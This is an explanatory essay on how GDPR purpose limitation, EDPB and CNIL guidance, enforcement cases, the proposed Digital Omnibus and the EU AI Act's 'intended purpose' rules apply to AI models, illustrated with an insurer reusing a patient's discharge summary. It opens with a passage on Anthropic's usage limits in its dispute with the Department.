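Anthropic also accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and based its limits on what it knew about its product. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, which a manufacturer is often the first to know. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law never anticipated, so restricting use to what is "lawful" was too weak a limit. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Free-speech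 groups went further, arguing in their *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's choices about Claude's design, including its safeguards.

Anthropic has the better argument about reliability, since a buyer who wants to use a product against its maker's safety advice can buy a different one. Its argument is weaker when the limit reflects a view about how a democracy should use surveillance. Many people may share that view, but they didn't elect Anthropic, and the next supplier may not hold it.

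Henderson and Lemley argue that statutes, rather than the company or the Department, should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones, because a company's private terms are hard to enforce and a poor way to make public rules. Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is outdated supports their view. If Congress banned the surveillance he objects to, the ban would apply to the Department whichever model it used, and "all lawful uses" would no longer include that surveillance.

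## How is GDPR purpose limitation enforced, and does it reach AI outputs?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts the purposes for which organisations may use personal data. It binds every controller, meaning any organisation that decides why and how to use such data. An insurer that files a discharge summary becomes the controller of its copy, even if it promised the hospital nothing. A page about an identifiable patient's heart failure is personal data whether a doctor or a model wrote it.

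The GDPR therefore applies where the technical controls stop, when an underwriter opens the file and changes the premium. It can't prevent this use of the file, but it can make it unlawful and let a regulator investigate and punish it.

### The rule and the compatibility test

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way incompatible with them. Article 5(2) adds that the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance. This helps with a problem in the audit that Tschantz, Datta and Wing designed, where a pass didn't prove that someone had acted only for the permitted purpose, because under the GDPR the insurer has to account for its use of the summary.

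Using personal data for a new purpose can be lawful if the person consents or an EU or national law provides for it. Otherwise, the controller has to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider. The table applies them to an insurer that received the summary to pay the hospital's bill and now wants to use it to set the patient's premium.

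| Factor | The insurer's case | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Both concern the patient's insurance, but one settles a past bill and the other predicts future costs | Arguable |
| Context of collection | The patient spoke to a doctor in confidence to get treatment | No |
| Nature of the data | Health data, which the GDPR specially protects | No |
| Consequences for the person | A higher premium, perhaps for years | No |
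| Safeguards | The insurer could keep claims files away from underwriters, but this use requires the opposite | No |

The first factor is the insurer's best argument, but in *Digi* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice read the factors as requiring a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original and new purposes, and a new use that fits people's legitimate expectations. Few patients expect a hospital bill to raise their premium, so the insurer would very probably fail the test.

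Safeguards can matter more for other uses. If the insurer wanted to find out which hospitals discharge heart patients too early, it could replace the patients' names with codes, because the answer doesn't depend on who they are. A premium has to apply to a particular person, so codes wouldn't help.

Even if its purpose is compatible, the insurer would also have to satisfy Article 9 to use a medical record. That article prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

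Purpose limitation mainly restricts changes of purpose. If an insurer asks applicants for their discharge summaries and says it will use the summaries for pricing, pricing is the original purpose and the compatibility test doesn't apply. The applicants' consent must still be freely given, which is doubtful when refusing ends the application, and national insurance law may limit what the insurer can ask. But Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't by itself stop an insurer that disclosed this use from the start.

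### Research and statistics

The GDPR treats further processing for research, statistics and public-interest archiving as compatible with the original purpose, as long as the controller applies suitable safeguards. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law), statistical results should be aggregate data, and nobody should use them to support decisions about a particular person. The insurer could count how many heart-failure patients return to hospital within a year, but it couldn't describe pricing one patient's policy as statistics.

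This boundary is harder to apply to AI models. Suppose the insurer trains a model on 10,000 discharge summaries to predict the costs of future applicants. The exemption probably doesn't cover this training, because the insurer built the model to make decisions about individuals, although it could argue that training only extracts general patterns. But most of those individuals are not patients in the training data. If the finished model contains no personal data about the patients, the GDPR might not restrict what the insurer does with it next.

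### How specific must a developer's purpose be?

A developer that trains a general-purpose model on personal data also has to state a purpose, although it can't know everything customers will do with the model. The national data protection authorities that enforce the GDPR coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) tells them to expect some detail from developers at each stage, such as the type of model, its expected functions and whatever they already know about its deployment. That could include whether the developer intends to sell the model or use it internally, and whether its aims are commercial or scientific.

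The French authority, the CNIL, is more concrete in its 2024 guidance, which accepts a purpose for a general-purpose system if the developer names the type of system and its technically feasible functions. It considers "developing a generative AI model" too vague, but developing a language model that can answer questions, translate, summarise and correct text specific enough. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) similarly warned in its 2024 consultation on generative AI that developers with very broad purposes would find it hard to explain which processing those purposes cover.

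Developers can work with this rule, but it uses "purpose" in a weak sense. "Summarising text" describes what the model can do, and it covers summaries for both the cardiologist and the underwriter. A regulator that accepts a list of capabilities as a purpose can check whether the developer was honest about what it was building, but can't use the list to rule out insurance pricing.

The deployer's purpose can be much narrower than the provider's. The ICO treats developing a model and developing an application based on it as different purposes, while the EDPB says that whether development and deployment have separate purposes depends on the case. They clearly differ for the hospital, which wants to write discharge summaries using a model the provider built to handle almost any text. If the hospital later trained a model on the stored summaries, it would have to justify that as a further purpose.

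If a model still contains personal data, the EDPB also expects the deployer to assess whether the developer processed that data unlawfully, for instance by checking where the data came from and whether a court or an authority has found an infringement. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can look up published decisions, but it can hardly investigate billions of web pages. The opinion allows for this by tying the depth of the check to the risks that the deployment poses to the people in the training data.

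### Anonymous models and identifiable patients

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, but the EDPB doesn't accept as a general rule that models are anonymous because their weights are only numbers, as some developers argue. A model can absorb personal data in its weights, and someone may be able to extract it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract training data about an individual or obtain it, even by accident, through ordinary requests. The assessment covers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

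Some models plainly fail, such as one trained on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. For others, authorities should look at how the developer selected and filtered the data, how it trained the model and which attacks it tested the model against. The EDPB cautions that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. If the developer's documents don't show that its measures worked, the authority can treat this as a failure of accountability.

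The standard also depends on who has access to the model. An authority may require less testing of an internal model because only employees can attack it, whereas an unknown number of people can attack a public model with unknown methods. This makes sense for preventing leaks but is awkward for purpose restrictions, because an insurer's private pricing model may qualify as anonymous more easily than a public research model, although outsiders know much less about what the insurer does with it.

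The EDPB states that even when a model is anonymous, the GDPR applies to personal data that a controller processes when deploying it. If a doctor pastes in a patient's record and asks for a summary, the GDPR covers both the record and the summary. It doesn't cover a general leaflet about low-salt diets, or a piece of software, written by the same model, so a provider couldn't use the GDPR to restrict the leaflet to medical use.

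### Cases that turned on purpose

In one of the simplest cases, a Belgian mayor sent an election message shortly before the 2018 local elections to residents who had emailed him about a planning matter. They complained, and in May 2019 the Belgian data protection authority fined him €2,000 for using their addresses for an incompatible purpose. The residents could easily detect the breach because they received the message themselves. It would be harder for a patient to detect that misused data had raised their insurance premium, because they would see only the new price.

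In the *Digi* case, a Hungarian internet provider copied customer data into a test database to fix a technical fault, then kept the copy for almost 18 months. In 2019, an ethical hacker got into the database, which held data on about 322,000 people, and told the company. Digi reported the incident to the Hungarian authority, which found that the company had broken both purpose limitation and the rule against keeping data longer than necessary. In May 2020, the authority fined Digi 100 million forints, then roughly €285,000.

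Digi challenged the decision, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Court held that purpose limitation doesn't prevent a company from copying customer data to run tests and correct errors, if this is compatible with the original purpose. It noted that fixing errors is linked to providing the service customers paid for. However, keeping the copy after the tests broke the limit on storage. The ruling therefore weakened the authority's argument about purpose but not its argument about storage time, which is also easier for a court to check than how close two purposes are.

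In another Hungarian case, decided in 2022, Budapest Bank had used AI to analyse recorded customer service calls for keywords and signs of emotion. It then ranked dissatisfied customers so that staff could decide whom to call back. The authority found breaches of several rules, including purpose limitation, and noted that the bank's own impact assessment had identified the processing as high-risk. It fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

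Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from websites and sold a search service to police forces. In 2022, after press reports and complaints, the Italian authority fined it €20 million. The authority found, among other violations, that Clearview had used the photographs for purposes other than those people had posted them for. It also ordered the company to delete the data of people in Italy. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it, so a fine is hard to collect.

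In 2023, Clearview successfully appealed against a separate £7.5 million fine in Britain, on the jurisdictional ground that it served only foreign law enforcement. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, more than three years after the fine, and sent the case back.

### Finding the breach

In the Belgian, *Digi* and Clearview cases, people outside the authority were the first to notice a problem. The patient in the running example can do the same by making an access request. Article 15 entitles people to learn what data a company holds about them, where it got the data and what purposes it uses the data for. If the insurer lists the discharge summary under "claims" and the patient's premium rises soon after, the patient has reason to complain, although there may be an innocent explanation.

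The authority can then demand information and enter the insurer's premises. These powers give it the access that a hospital or an AI provider would need to audit the insurer's use of information but doesn't have. An investigator could compare the premium with the one the pricing system would have calculated without the summary. The authority still needs a reason to investigate this insurer, and staff with the time and skill to understand its pricing.

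The maximum fine for breaching a basic principle is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Britain uses the same percentage, so the maximum for an insurer with a turnover of £1 billion is £40 million. That would not deter the insurer in the earlier example if its chance of being caught were one in fifty, because deterrence would then require a fine of £50 million. If the chance were one in five, £5 million would be enough. Authorities would therefore achieve more by detecting more breaches than by threatening larger fines.

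Statistics on fines don't show how often authorities punish breaches of purpose limitation. The best-known public list, the law firm CMS's GDPR Enforcement Tracker, puts it in one category with the other general principles of data processing. Authorities also tend to cite several breaches in one decision. In the Clearview case, it is impossible to tell how much of the €20 million fine was for the change of purpose and how much for the lack of a legal basis.

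### Ordering a company to delete a model

A fine alone lets the company keep whatever it built from the data. According to the EDPB, an authority can also limit the processing or order the company to erase the part of a dataset that was processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, the cost and whether retraining would solve the problem.

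Deletion could well be proportionate for a small model that one company trained on one hospital's records. An authority seems very unlikely to order the deletion of a large general-purpose model if its developer misused the same records, which would be a tiny share of the training data. If the model were open-weight, the order would also not affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

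The best-known deletion orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. In 2019, it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021, an FTC settlement required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the models it had built with users' photographs. Everalbum had combined millions of faces from those photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition for business customers. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

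The FTC brought these cases even though US federal law has no general rule of purpose limitation. In the first two, it used its power against deceptive practices and judged each company by its own statements about data. A declared use therefore has some legal force, but a company that promised nothing would be harder to pursue. All three orders concerned specialised products, each controlled by a single company, so they are weak precedents for a general-purpose model with thousands of deployers.

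Europe's most prominent dispute over a general-purpose model ended without a ruling on the model. In August 2024, the Irish authority went to court to stop X from training its Grok model on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed for training between May and August, and the case closed on 4 September when X made that commitment permanent. The settlement didn't require X to delete Grok. On the day the case closed, the Irish authority sent the EDPB the questions that led to *Opinion 28/2024*.

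Authorities have come closer to ordering purpose controls than to specifying how those controls should work. The order against Budapest Bank removed one function from a piece of software. The FTC's 2019 order barred Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if people had given them for a security feature. Facebook could choose its own technical means, such as purpose labels, but had to submit to outside assessments. This division of labour seems sensible, because a regulator can forbid a use without designing the company's databases.

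The EDPB also suggests technical measures a developer could take to reduce the effect its data processing has on people. These include filters to keep personal data out of a model's answers and watermarks to reduce the risk of unlawful reuse.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their position. The changes aren't law, because Parliament still has to settle its own position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council.

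The Commission's proposal to change the definition of personal data mattered most for the scope of purpose limitation. The Commission wanted the law to state that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation can. Suppose the hospital removed the names from its summaries and sent them to an analytics company that had no means of identifying the patients. Under the Commission's wording, purpose limitation wouldn't bind that company, even if it might later pass the files to someone who could identify them.

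The member states rejected this change. They kept the existing definition and added provisions on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace identifying details, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had objected to the Commission's version.

The package would also strengthen the exemption for research. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, treats further processing for research as compatible with the original purpose, without an assessment under Article 6(4). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that this weakens purpose limitation, especially because the Commission also proposed a broad definition of research that could cover commercial AI development.

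The GDPR already presumes that research is compatible, so the change to the compatibility test matters much less than the definition of research. The June draft requires research to be autonomous and independent, to follow a recognised method and to aim at increasing society's knowledge, but allows it to serve a commercial interest as well. An insurer that kept its pricing model secret would struggle to meet that definition, but a company that published a paper about its new language model might have a better chance.

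Another provision concerns the legal basis for using personal data in AI. The GDPR lets a controller rely on a "legitimate interest" unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group founded by the privacy activist Max Schrems, says the October text would in effect presume that AI companies' interests prevail. It calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that the article's safeguards merely repeat existing duties.

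The June draft was more cautious. It said that AI development "may be regarded" as a legitimate interest where appropriate, and it kept the exception for cases where people's rights outweigh that interest. It also said that the GDPR's other principles would still apply. If the final law keeps that rule, a legitimate interest wouldn't make an incompatible purpose compatible. noyb's concern is still reasonable, because a presumption in favour of AI companies could make authorities more willing to accept a change of purpose.

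The Council of the EU's June draft also contains something close to a legal duty to build a purpose control. A developer that finds health data or other sensitive data accidentally included in its training set would normally have to remove it. If removal were impossible or required disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to stop the model from using the data to produce outputs or disclosing it. For a large model, this would probably mean a combination of training and filters, which can fail. The exception wouldn't cover sensitive data that users supply during deployment, so it wouldn't help a hospital that pasted in a patient's record.

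Companies could find it easier to refuse patients' access requests. The Commission proposed letting companies reject requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The member states' June draft would instead require the company to show that the person intended to abuse the right. A patient who suspects that an insurer misused a summary has a good data protection reason to ask, but under the Commission's version the insurer could argue that the patient only wanted evidence for a dispute about the premium.

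In March 2026, the EU's heads of government asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of the year. This package now looks unlikely to meet that deadline. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks in Parliament paused in December because the EPP, Parliament's largest political group, was divided.

### Purpose limitation for models

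Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to restrict the purposes models can be used for, even when the models contain no personal data. In their example, patients who want to improve the diagnosis of depression volunteer voice recordings for a psychiatric model. An insurer, or a company that assesses job interviews, then obtains the model and uses it against other people with depression.

If the researchers anonymised the recordings before training, the GDPR doesn't restrict the training. If the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't restrict its transfer to the insurer either. The purpose for which the volunteers originally gave their recordings then has no legal effect on the model.

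Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's two rules would tie a model's training and later use to the purposes for which its data was collected, so the insurer couldn't lawfully obtain the depression model. They hope these limits would reduce the power companies gain over society by accumulating models, and suggest using the AI Act's database of high-risk systems as a starting point for supervision.

Their description of the gap is accurate for the volunteers but somewhat too broad for the people the insurer later tests. Running the model on a customer's voice produces information about that customer's health. This is new processing of personal data, so the insurer needs a legal basis and an exception to the ban on processing health data. The bank in Hungary broke the GDPR by analysing callers' emotions, regardless of whose voices the software had learned from. Existing law lacks a check before the model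 changes hands, when stopping its misuse would be much easier than finding every call on which the insurer ran it.

The proposal suits the depression model, which does one thing, but a general-purpose model has no comparable purpose to limit. Its training data comes from millions of people who wrote for different reasons, so a rule that allowed only purposes compatible with all of theirs would permit almost no use. This is the earlier problem of combining policies from many inputs, on a much larger scale. If the developer could instead state a purpose as broad as "assisting users with text", the insurer's pricing would comply and the rule would be ineffective.

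Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rule only to specialised models, or to the extra training that turns a general model into a specialised one. A hospital that adapted a language model with its psychiatric notes could then use the adapted version only for care, while the original stayed unrestricted. This would protect the volunteers in the voice example. It wouldn't cover an insurer that got similar results by giving an unmodified model good instructions, which becomes easier as general-purpose models improve.

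### The AI Act's "intended purpose"

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't close the gap, because it applies only when a system reaches the market and doesn't treat the reuse of a model as a risk in its own right. The Act does cover some changes of purpose, though, including reuse for insurance pricing.

Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, which include recruitment as well as risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, so it covers both misuses in the voice example. Deployers of high-risk systems must take technical and organisational measures to use them according to the provider's instructions. Because those instructions reflect the provider's intended purpose, this duty makes that purpose legally binding on the deployer.

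But the duty covers only high-risk systems. Annex III doesn't list an assistant that drafts discharge summaries for a doctor to check, although medical device rules could make some clinical tools high-risk. If the assistant isn't high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require the hospital to keep to the assistant's declared use. Only the provider's contract or, for the patients' data, the GDPR could require that.

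Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. This expressly applies to general-purpose systems. An insurer that set up an ordinary chatbot to price health policies would therefore have to manage the system's risks, document it, keep logs, provide for human oversight and register it in the EU database. The insurer would also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using the system.

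The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply information, but not if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A purpose restriction in the provider's terms has a legal effect even if the provider never enforces it, because it moves more of the burden to the insurer. Providers therefore have an incentive to write broad prohibitions even if they don't intend to check what customers do.

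None of this forbids the insurer from pricing with AI. The AI Act allows it if the insurer meets the requirements for a high-risk system. The Act does not require anyone to ask whether the people behind the training data would have agreed to this use. It also applies only when an AI system is used. An underwriter who reads the discharge summary and raises the premium by hand has no duties under the Act, although the GDPR applies to that decision in the same way.

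These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate law on AI, which passed before the changes to the GDPR. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval of the law on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including insurance pricing, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, an insurer that turns a general-purpose model into a pricing tool must comply with the GDPR, but not with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.
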